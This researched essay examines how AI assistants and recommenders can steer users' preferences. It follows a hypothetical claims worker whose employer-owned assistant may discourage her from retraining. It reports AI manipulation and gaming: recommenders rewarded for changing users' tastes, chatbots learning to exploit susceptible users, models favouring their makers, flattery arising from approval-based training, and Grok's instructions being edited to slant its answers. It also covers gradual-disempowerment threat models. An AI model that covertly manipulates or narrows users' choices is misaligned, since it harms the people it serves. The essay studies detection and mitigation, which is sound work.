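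Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that the most effective use of power is to shape what people want, so that they have no grievances. He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls on air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel, waited until 1962, and the company hardly had to say anything to cause the delay.

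Lukes's theory requires a judgement about what people would want if nobody had power over them, and critics have asked who is entitled to make that judgement. Crenson's comparison with a second city partly avoids this problem, because it shows what similar people did in a different situation. For Nora, the equivalent would be a similar office without the assistant. Elster also objected that people's resignation can suit the powerful without the powerful having caused it. Nobody made the fox dislike grapes, and Nora's employer might benefit from her contentment without having produced it.

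### Which Nora should the assistant serve?

Suppose now that the employer has no stake in the matter and the assistant's only goal is to serve Nora. If its advice can change what she values, it still isn't clear what serving her means. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state this puzzle in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Developers usually train a system to maximise one fixed score for how well it serves a person. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a family of scores,

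R_θ(s, a, s′)

which is the value of taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The symbol θ stands for the person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the system's actions can change it. One version of the person may then approve of an action that another version rejects.

Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob never wants to see conspiracy content now, but he would always want it after the change. Nora's case could have the same structure. Suppose that each year the assistant either pushes her toward insurance or leaves her alone. With her original values, she rates a year of pushing at −10. That year changes her values, and she then rates further pushing at +10. She rates a year without pushing at 0 under either set of values, and such a year returns her to her original ones.

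Suppose the assistant pushes for five years. If we rate each year by Nora's values at the time, the total is −10 + 4 × 10 = 30, so a system that maximised this total would push. If we rate every year by her values at the end, the total is 50 and the case for pushing is even stronger. If we rate every year by her values at the start, the total is −50 and the system would leave her alone.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose values should count. They find that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use.

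| Whose values should count? | Why it seems right | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's at each moment | She is the one living through it | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Nora's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Nora's at the start | The system gains nothing just from changing her later judgement | It can hold her to wishes she has good reason to drop |
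| Those she would have had without the assistant | She can still develop naturally | The assistant can't help her improve on that path, and may still influence her badly |
| Nora's at each moment, but only if her values develop as they would have without the assistant | It rules out influence | Often the system may do nothing at all |
| Nora's now, ignoring the future | Long-term schemes earn nothing | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system is less capable |
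| One "correct" set, such as those she would have without her biases | It screens out mistakes | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Those of every possible Nora, who must all prefer the assistant's behaviour to its doing nothing | It leaves no version of her worse off | A single version can block useful help |

Developers already use some of these answers, without necessarily having chosen them. A recommender that learns from clicks over time uses the first, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Carroll and colleagues study a simple case with two states of mind and no way back from the second. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change if the changed person gives a higher average score than the unchanged person ever could. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished replies is closer to the second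 answer, which may help explain why chatbots flatter users.

Serving the values a person starts with can go badly wrong, though it may sound safest. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became. Similarly, an assistant might keep pressing Nora to be a nurse after she had tried nursing and hated it. And if it first recorded her values after two years of steering, it would protect the values the steering had produced.

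Few people would side with the conspiracy theorist in Bob's case, but Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome. If the assistant were helping Nora overcome a fear of hospitals, many people would side with the later Nora, even if the earlier one had objected. We can't tell from the ratings alone which version of a person is right. How the change came about also matters, and the researchers acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about that. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this puzzle.

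### Asking questions instead of nudging

Koralus's proposal is about how people change their minds. He thinks people will need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face, but he fears that they will end up living by someone else's priorities. His model for a better assistant is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students have faced the main questions without trying to convert them. If a question leads Nora to change her mind by her own standards, the new view is hers, no matter who asked the question.

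Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if it would survive the relevant questions the person might consider. Nobody could work through them all, so he asks only that people respond to such questions when they arise. His example is a hurried customer on a food delivery site who would normally order fish and vegetables, and would still do so after reflection. A banner showing what is popular makes the customer afraid of missing out, and they order something else. The banner may be accurate and it removes no options, but it leads the customer to a choice they wouldn't defend.

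An assistant built on this model might ask Nora what attracts her to nursing, how she would pay her bills while training, and whether she has talked to a nurse. She could still decide to stay in insurance. The assistant would have done its job if she stood by her decision after considering those questions.

Koralus also argues that steering can harm people collectively, because they learn which choices work partly by trying different ones and seeing what happens. If one assistant guided thousands of workers using the same picture of the job market, fewer would try anything else, and they might be slow to discover that the picture was out of date. Similarly, he suggests that enrolling everyone in the same kind of pension fund may serve them well today but leave them less able to adapt if conditions change.

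The proposal's obvious weakness is that whoever selects the questions can use them to steer the user. Koralus concedes that a manipulator can resemble a philosopher, and he requires the assistant itself to aim at the truth, which would be hard to check from outside. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to put users off a trip with a discouraging question. An assistant could likewise ask Nora about night shifts every week and never ask whether she is bored, even though each question would be fair by itself. It is also unclear which version of Nora should decide what is relevant, since after years in insurance she may see no point in questions about nursing. And Koralus hasn't tested his design on users, who may not want more questions when they came for an answer.

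He does say that users should own their assistants, keep their conversations private and be able to stop anyone else from changing how the assistant works. Nora's assistant belongs to her employer. Even if it asked excellent questions, the company could replace them at any time without telling her, and Pettit would still call that power domination.

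## Who could steer a population this way, and what would it take?

Nora's employer can steer only its own staff. The most popular chatbots reach far more people, so whoever controls one might be able to influence much of a population. This could be a company, a government, a few people inside a company, or an AI system with goals of its own.

### Companies that sell advertising

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first to American adults on the free version or the low-cost Go subscription. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the service covered 89 countries. (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to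 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.)

OpenAI chooses advertisements using the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to earlier advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what the user wants over several turns, and an auction among advertisers. OpenAI's August announcement mentions looking for a job as one reason people use ChatGPT. If Nora asked ChatGPT how to pay her bills while retraining, she might see an advertisement from a lender or a private college.

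OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels them as sponsored and keeps them visually separate from the answers. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an advertisement, but they can't read anyone's chats. During the test, OpenAI kept advertisements away from conversations about health and politics. Users can turn off personalisation. They can also avoid advertisements by paying for a higher subscription or accepting fewer free messages.

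If OpenAI keeps these promises, users can see the steering and take it into account. Advertising could also give people more options, as the company argues, by showing them things they might not otherwise have found. Nora might discover a hospital's paid traineeship this way, but she is less likely to see the college's evening course if the college can't afford to advertise.

OpenAI's promise about answers matters most, because the experiments with sponsored books and flights showed how easily a chatbot can work promotion into its advice. Users can't check whether the company keeps this promise. OpenAI reports that ads have not affected its measures of trust and that people seldom dismiss the ads. This is weak reassurance, because most people in the experiment on financial advice called their assistant helpful even when it was misdirecting them.

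Some providers make broader pledges. OpenAI's published rules say a model must not steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and Anthropic says it doesn't want its model, Claude, to put the company's interests first when helping people. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour their makers by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of favouring their makers, but those from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI responded relatively favourably to theirs. For example, when shown a post by an Anthropic customer who had waited over a month for help with a bill, a Claude model advised the user to keep their subscription.

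The effect was modest, with xAI's models scoring 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean always favouring their own company and always criticising the others. Finke and Casper don't know whether any developer intended the bias. They could detect it only by comparing many answers, so a company's interests could influence what millions of people read without users noticing, and perhaps without the company knowing.

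### Governments

Governments have tried to guide their citizens' choices for years, but mostly without tailoring the message to each person. Neither the American nudge units nor the Chinese officials who posted under false names used a system that learned from each citizen's responses.

A government can also influence people through chatbots it doesn't run. China, for example, requires companies to keep certain political content out of their AI services. Elsewhere it is harder to tell whether a government is involved. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90 percent of questions asked in Russian about Vladimir Putin, compared with 19 percent in English. This limits what Russian speakers can learn from the chatbot, but it doesn't show that any government asked for the difference.

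Some governments are building their own AI models. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, name Singapore, Indonesia and Switzerland, and welcome their models as alternatives to commercial ones because they are free of the profit motive. A public model would remove advertisers' influence, but a government would control it, so it would need Schmidt's safeguards of transparency and democratic control.

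More extensive steering by states is still a projection. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to make surveillance more pervasive and accurate, and suggest that a state could then predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. If an official assistant handled benefits, training and job placement for everyone, the government would also have the kind of influence over people's careers that Nora's employer has over hers.

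### A few people with access to the instructions

A small group can change a chatbot's answers without retraining the model. They can edit its system prompt, the instructions that developers give it for every conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that several parties may be able to change these instructions at any time, and that users can't see the changes or their effects.

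The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people can question publicly on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describe a series of changes to Grok in 2025.

| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Blocked it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation | Users found the change; xAI blamed an employee and reversed it |
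| May | An employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok repeated the claim in public; xAI disabled it |
| By 6 July | Told it to give "politically incorrect" answers | Grok praised Hitler; xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction |
| 11 July | Told it not to trust the mainstream media blindly | Answers moved further to the right |
| 15 July | Restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | Not reported |

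*The New York Times* measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under its old and new instructions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData (2025) quotes the newspaper as finding that about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues. The Decoder reports that a version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. This suggests that the slant came largely from the instructions rather than the model's training.

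A handful of people can therefore change a popular chatbot's political answers within days and at almost no cost. The people who changed Grok's answers had less control over which ones changed, and users soon noticed the crudest results. None of these reports measured whether Grok's users changed their opinions.

Changes that depend on who is asking are harder to notice. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, randomly varying the political identity that the user revealed in small talk. On abortion, Grok 3 adjusted its answers to suit both liberals and conservatives, while the later Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Grok also adjusted its answers on gun control, although the users had given no opinion on it. An audit that measured only the average position would have missed the change between versions. Outsiders usually can't tell whether such behaviour comes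 from training, instructions or a filter, so they can't tell whether anyone intended it.

### Could people lose control without anyone taking it?

There is no documented case of an AI system steering a population toward a goal of its own. The chatbots that learned to manipulate simulated users were trained to raise a score their developers had chosen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever sought power.

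Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without human work. About 60 percent of American national output goes to workers as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. If AI does more of the work, companies that insist on employing people will lose out to those that don't, and less money will reach workers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue.

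They make a similar argument about culture. A set of ideas that badly harmed its followers has usually died out with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, harmful ideas could keep spreading without that limit.

Each change could also make the others worse. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against rules that would restrain them. State support for people who lose their jobs to AI is a sensible remedy, but it may backfire by making them dependent on the state just as it stops relying on their taxes. People might stay rich by today's standards while losing influence over what the economy produces, or in the worst case become unable to afford basic goods.

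In this scenario, Nora's options would narrow without anyone controlling the process or intending the result. She might find that nobody needed claims processors and that she couldn't afford to retrain. The paper gives reasons to expect this but no measurements, though it suggests some that could be made, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

Anthropic has studied a milder, individual form of disempowerment in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for three patterns: the chatbot encouraged distorted beliefs, the user relied on it to judge what was right or important, or the user handed over personal decisions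 and actions. To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to severely distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to severely distort actions. But if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have the potential to severely distort beliefs.

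These figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers found evidence in 0.048 percent of conversations that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 percent that they had acted against their own values. They consider both rates minimums, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1 percent of those about education and careers. The low rate for careers is mildly reassuring for Nora, but the model rated each conversation separately, so it couldn't have detected that her assistant had left nursing out of every conversation for two years.

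No one in this study seems to have been trying to steer the users. Many asked the chatbot who was right or what to write to a partner, then accepted the answer with little objection. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, they approved of those with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. Training a chatbot on user approval could therefore encourage potentially harmful responses. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say why.

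Sharma and colleagues suggest that if people who work with AI outcompete those who work without it, and their work expresses the AI's values more than their own, human influence could weaken before AI replaces anyone.

### What would large-scale steering need?

To steer a population's choices for years, a controller would need people's attention, information about them, a lasting goal, few competing sources of advice and little outside scrutiny.

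Some companies already have many people's attention. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and Sanders and Schneier wrote in December 2025 that about half of Americans used AI daily. But to steer a particular decision, whoever controls an AI system needs users' attention on that decision, which is easier to get for shopping or careers than for politics, which users seldom raise.

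Large providers also have a lot of personal data. Chat histories can include worries and plans that people wouldn't enter on a form, and language models can infer traits that users haven't stated. It is less clear how much this helps, since personalisation added little to persuasion in the largest political experiments.

Keeping the same goal for years is harder. Grok's instructions changed several times in July 2025 alone. Companies replace their models and managers, and elected governments lose power. But a company that finds a profitable way to steer people has a reason to continue whoever is in charge, so steering that lasts for years is more likely to serve a company's revenue than anyone's ideology.

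People can still get advice from competing sources. On abortion, Timoneda found that OpenAI's system agreed with whoever asked, Google's took no position, and Anthropic's answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Anyone who consulted two systems might notice the disagreement. But comparing chatbots won't reveal a bias they share, such as the preference for existing policies found in six of them. Switching assistants may also become harder as one learns more about its user. Sanders and Schneier compare this to the time people put into building a following on a social network, and suggest that regulators require companies to let people take their data elsewhere.

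Outside checks are weak, but they exist. Timoneda argues that companies can change a chatbot's political answers without notice and that nobody outside the companies reviews them. Yet users and journalists exposed the changes to Grok, and academics measured how models treat their makers. Such checks work best on public chatbots that anyone can question.

In some ways, Nora's employer is better placed to steer her than a global company would be. It has her career records, a steady reason to keep her, and her attention whenever she asks its private assistant about work. Outsiders can't test that assistant. The employer's main weakness is that she can open another chatbot on her phone. Large-scale steering might therefore come from thousands of employers that each want to keep their staff, with no central controller or plan.

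### Would it work?

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could steer a population this way. Persuasion tends to weaken outside short experiments. The government nudges and the eight-week chatbot experiment on basic income both had small effects. People also ignore advice, hear other views and stop using products they distrust.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related objection that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. In the past, people have organised against technologies, fought over them and changed how they developed. Jedlička expects AI to provoke similar conflicts, perhaps well before the most advanced systems arrive.

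Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that people may notice what is happening, but argue that economic pressure could weaken the political and cultural means of resisting it. Jedlička seems right that people would fight a visible loss such as mass unemployment. The objection is weaker when private advice narrows people's options, because they may not notice. The freedom to leave would not protect them either if they didn't realise they had a reason to go.

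How far rival advice protects people depends on how many of them hear it. Suppose 10,000 workers are thinking about changing careers. An assistant used by 6,000 of them lowers the share who leave by 2 percentage points, and a rival used by the other 4,000 raises it by 2 points. The first keeps 120 people in their jobs and the second draws 80 out, so the net effect is only 40. If the first assistant had 9,500 users and the rival 500, the net effect would be 180. The first assistant would be no more persuasive than before, but fewer people would be hearing the other side. (Even in the more balanced case, the two assistants together would have changed 200 people's careers.)

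Small effects can also add up when people face the same decision repeatedly. Suppose that each year 10 percent of the staff who haven't yet applied for outside training would do so, and that the assistant lowers this to 8.6 percent, matching the 1.4-point average effect of the government nudges. After five years, 64 percent would never have applied, compared with 59 percent without the steering. In a workforce of 10,000, that is about 470 more people. The calculation assumes that the push works equally well every year, so it may overstate the effect if people learn to ignore a familiar prompt.

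Averages can also hide large effects on a few people, such as the susceptible minority that the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to exploit. In the Anthropic study, potential harm was more common among users who were vulnerable or who depended on the chatbot. A controller that wanted to win a close election or keep a few hundred key staff might need to influence only such people.

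The sceptics have the better case when they doubt that one controller could move a whole country toward a chosen way of life. Their case is weaker for narrower decisions, such as which book to buy or which course to take, when people ask one adviser and act on its answer.

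## Can steering be detected, and can systems be built to avoid it?

Nora can see every suggestion the assistant makes, but not the ones it would have made if her employer didn't mind whether she left. Suppose an assistant without the employer's aim would mention nursing in 10 percent of its conversations with her about work, and hers mentions it in 5 percent. Over 20 conversations, she would have a 36 percent chance of never hearing about nursing. With the other assistant the chance would still be 12 percent, so hearing nothing would tell her very little. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 435 conversations with each assistant. (The rates are invented.)

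Comparing suggestions with a colleague might not reveal steering. The colleague has different records, so the suggestions could differ even without steering. And if the employer steers everyone, both assistants will leave out the same careers.

### Four ways to get a comparison

Researchers have several ways to find out what a system would have shown or done otherwise.

| Method | What it compares | Access it needs | What it misses |
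|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Fake users who differ in one known way | The ability to open and automate accounts | How real people change |
| Donated data | What different real users saw | Users' consent and a way to copy their records | What the same user would otherwise have seen |
| Groups left without the system | Similar people with and without it | Control over who gets it | Effects that also reach the group without it |
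| Reachability checks | What a user sees now and what other behaviour could bring up | The model, or a good copy of it | Whether anyone would think of behaving that way |

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of TikTok, describes the most precise test accounts so far. The researchers recorded the data the app sent to the company while one account watched videos. They then replayed that data from new accounts, which gave those accounts the same history. In a check, four of these clones received cooking videos at rates the researchers couldn't distinguish from the original's. If one clone then skips cooking videos and another keeps watching them, any lasting difference between their feeds comes from that choice or from chance. Nora has only one history, so she can't make this comparison.

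TikTok's feed adapted quickly to what an account watched. The researchers had an account watch 25 videos about sports betting from the search page, then watch any more that appeared in its feed. Of the feed's next 200 videos, 44.5 percent were about sports betting, compared with 1.5 percent for an account that skipped everything. But a fake account has no tastes to change, so this method can measure how a feed behaves but not how it affects people. The researchers also had to get around the app's security, which few auditors could do.

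Donated records come from real people, but they list only what the system displayed. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) uses similar data, the viewing records of 27,000 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The records show how long people watched and whether they complained, but not the app's ranking scores or the order of its recommendations. A researcher with such records can't tell which videos were nearly shown. People who donate their records may also differ from those who would refuse.

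Comparing people who use a system with a group left without it gives the best evidence of its effects on them. Gauthier and colleagues could do this on X without the company's help because X lets users switch its algorithm off. Usually only the company can run such a comparison, unless a law obliges it to cooperate, and it has little reason to publish evidence that its product manipulates people. Nora's employer could easily give 500 new employees a plain search page instead of the assistant and, two years later, count how many had applied for outside training. Whoever runs the comparison must also choose what the group without the system gets instead, which could change the result. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists several options for a social platform: random recommendations, newest posts first, a competitor's recommender, or no platform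 at all.

Reachability checks avoid that choice, but an auditor can't run them without access to the model. Dean, Curmei and their colleagues had to train their own.

### What would count as manipulation by a machine?

A comparison can show that a system changed what people did, but not that it manipulated them. Definitions of manipulation written for people depend on what the manipulator wanted or knew, so they are hard to apply to software. Carroll, Chan and colleagues divide the problem into four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

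A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives with a causal diagram like Kasirzadeh and Evans's. As they pointed out, a system may never exploit an incentive it has. It could also manipulate people without one. For example, a language model might pick up manipulative phrases by imitating novels. It can be unclear how to draw the diagram, too, since nobody knows exactly how to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences.

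A system has intent in the sense used here if it behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some goal, whether or not it has a mind. One proposed test is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts. If Nora stopped reacting to news of redundancies and the assistant switched to warnings about her pension, with the same effect on her plans, that would look less like an accident. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition, a system can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram has a path from its decision through that outcome to its reward. A correct diagram can therefore rule out intent but can't establish it. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that leaves it out would count an assistant as a manipulator even if it frightened Nora only once, while trying out headlines at random.

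Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The obvious way to measure it is to ask people, but they can be wrong about how software works, and the question itself may prompt them to say they noticed something. Like Klenk, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) counts guilt trips as manipulation even when they are open, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but don't accept it. This division seems too simple, because a guilt trip fits neither category well.

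Judging whether a system harmed someone requires comparing how they fared with how they would otherwise have fared. For Nora, this means estimating how she would have changed without the system, and someone again has to decide what "without the system" means. Comparing her with her earlier self instead would count everything she learned as damage. Treating all deliberate influence as manipulation would wrongly include a program that chooses maths exercises to improve pupils' understanding, since its purpose is to change what they believe about maths.

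An assistant that learned from staff ratings to reassure Nora would have an incentive to influence her, and she probably wouldn't notice. It is debatable whether the assistant intended to influence her, and whether it harmed her depends on how her life would have gone otherwise. Carroll, Chan and colleagues conclude that without an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable tools for detecting it, nobody can rule out that existing systems have learned to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

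### How do developers test for manipulation?

A developer can still measure parts of the problem. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their minds or behaviour.

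Participants first gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a choice between food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side but not to deceive. For the rest, the hidden instruction also told the model to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants could act on their final view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. (The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, which the researchers explained at the end.)

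When the model was instructed to use eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 percent of its replies in the policy conversations contained at least one of them. When it was given only the hidden aim, 8.8 percent did. Both versions changed policy views more often than the cards did, but the version told to use the tactics was not significantly more persuasive than the other.

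The pattern varied by subject. On investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already leaned toward. On supplements, the version with only a hidden aim was worse at this than the cards. Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests a model in one country can't assume the results will hold elsewhere.

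The cards were also one-sided, so the study measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading, not the full effect of the influence. A more important limitation for narrowing is that the eight tactics that a language model counted in each reply were all things a chatbot might say. The count would miss an assistant that narrowed someone's options by never mentioning nursing. Averages over ordinary participants could also miss harm to a few susceptible people.

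DeepMind published some of these results when it released Gemini 3. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related behaviour in documents about their models. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute took part in the large political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which measured persuasion and accuracy but not manipulation itself.

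Tests with simulated users are cheaper, but they can't show whether a real person would change their mind. They may also give an inaccurate picture of how the model behaves with real people. In the DeepMind study, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones.

### Penalising changes in the user

Designers could also try to remove the problem during training. In the 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues, a simulated recommender scored higher by changing its users' tastes, and the researchers propose penalising it for this. They first train a model on records of what users were offered and what they chose, then use it to predict how people's tastes would develop under a new recommender before it is deployed. They define "safe shifts" as changes in taste they don't expect to be harmful, and penalise the recommender for moving users away from them.

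In practice, the recommender scores each item x by three sets of tastes:

score = u(now) · x + u(start) · x + u(unaided) · x

The combined score adds up the user's interest in an item under three sets of tastes: those they have now, those they had at the start, and those they would have developed unaided. Suppose the assistant has raised Nora's interest in insurance to 0.9 and lowered her interest in nursing to 0.3. She started at 0.2 and 0.7, and would have drifted to 0.3 and 0.6 unaided. An insurance item beats a nursing item by 0.9 to 0.3 on her present tastes alone, but loses by 1.4 to 1.6 on the combined score. The system therefore gains less from having changed her.

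In the simulation, the penalty raised the value of the planning recommender's choices, judged by users' original tastes, from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, but was only about 8 percent lower than with the recommender that didn't plan ahead. These figures assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. The recommender did almost as well when it was trained on a learned model of users instead. That model overestimated the unpenalised system's value by original tastes, at 1.28 instead of −0.08, but still ranked the penalised system higher.

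The method's weak point is its estimate of unaided drift. Carroll and colleagues would ideally like to know how a person's tastes would develop if they could see and consider everything available. As a substitute, they use how tastes would develop if a recommender chose at random. But random choices depend on what is in the catalogue. If 90 of every 100 items in the assistant's catalogue are internal vacancies, a random selection will mostly show Nora internal vacancies, and a drift toward insurance will look natural. Her employer could change the baseline just by adding vacancies. The researchers also acknowledge that the method will penalise some harmless changes, because nobody can list every safe one.

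### Removing the reward for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving a system no credit for reward it gains by changing something "delicate", such as a person's tastes. The paper calls something delicate if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be. The method scores each action as if the person's tastes had developed as they would have under some default behaviour, and counts the action's other effects as usual.

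In the earlier 30-day example, showing Nora ten frightening articles about redundancies raised her click rate on internal vacancies from 30 to 60 percent. That plan produced 13 clicks, compared with 10.5 for showing her nursing items. If training counts the later clicks at the original 30 percent rate, the plan scores only 7, so training no longer rewards the system for choosing it over the nursing items.

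The system can still respond to changes it didn't seek. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream. It can take a long route for a small reward, or push a bystander into a river and take a short route for a large reward. An agent trained by their method takes the long route, but if the bystander ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short one. Likewise, if Nora lost interest in nursing after talking to a nurse, the assistant could stop suggesting it.

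In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, users' tastes drifted more slowly with this method than under ordinary training. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Tastes still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. If the articles that interest someone most also radicalise them, a system can do harm even when it isn't rewarded for changing their tastes.

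Here too, the designer has to choose a baseline, and can freeze the person's tastes as they are today, forecast how they would normally develop, or simulate a recommender the designer trusts. Beyond a single step, designers can't calculate the effect the method needs from experiments alone, so they must also rely on assumptions about how people change. Farquhar et al. and Carroll et al. tested their methods only in simulation, and neither paper reports that a company has used one.

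### Asking people how they want to change

Both methods treat changes in taste as suspect, but people welcome some of them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no causal analysis can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because a system would also have to know people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone might enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out.

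People also care about how they change. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would affect someone's tastes and ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about violence. The recommender could also show people its estimate of their tastes and let them correct it.

This lets the person the system affects choose the baseline, which is an advantage over leaving the choice to the designer. But the proposal includes no experiment, and it assumes that the system can predict the change well enough to describe it. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might learn to change what people want to want, and then get their permission honestly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people before a change what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether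 they approve of the change. They point out that a platform may not want to act on the answers.

### Do feed controls change what people see?

Companies have deployed a simpler version of this idea, in which users tell a feed what they want. On 13 October 2026, Facebook began letting people describe their interests in their own words (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Users can add topics to the list of interests the system has inferred for them, remove topics from it, or type a request into a chatbot. If they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. The company says recommendations update in real time.

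Trattner points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026) that Facebook combines these instructions with its existing signals, so it is unclear what happens when a user asks for one thing and then clicks on another. Some controls also expire or wear off. Meta (2026) says that a written request on Threads, another of its apps, adjusts the feed for three days. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but then starts learning from their behaviour again.

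The best evidence on whether controls work comes from the cloned TikTok accounts. In one test, Kaplan and colleagues started with accounts that had been watching cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for clones that kept watching it and 16 percent for those that skipped it. For clones that marked every cooking video "Not Interested", the share was 4.75 percent, not significantly different from that of an account that had never shown an interest in cooking. Across 15 further runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting, the "Not Interested" button worked significantly better than skipping in ten.

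The effect didn't always last. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest and watched the topic again whenever it appeared. Among those that had only skipped videos, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five sports betting runs. It returned less often for accounts that had used the button. A feed should respond this way when someone has changed their mind, but a single lapse could bring betting videos back to someone trying to give up gambling. Trattner therefore argues that when a user pauses a topic for a month, the pause should hold even if they read a related article in the meantime.

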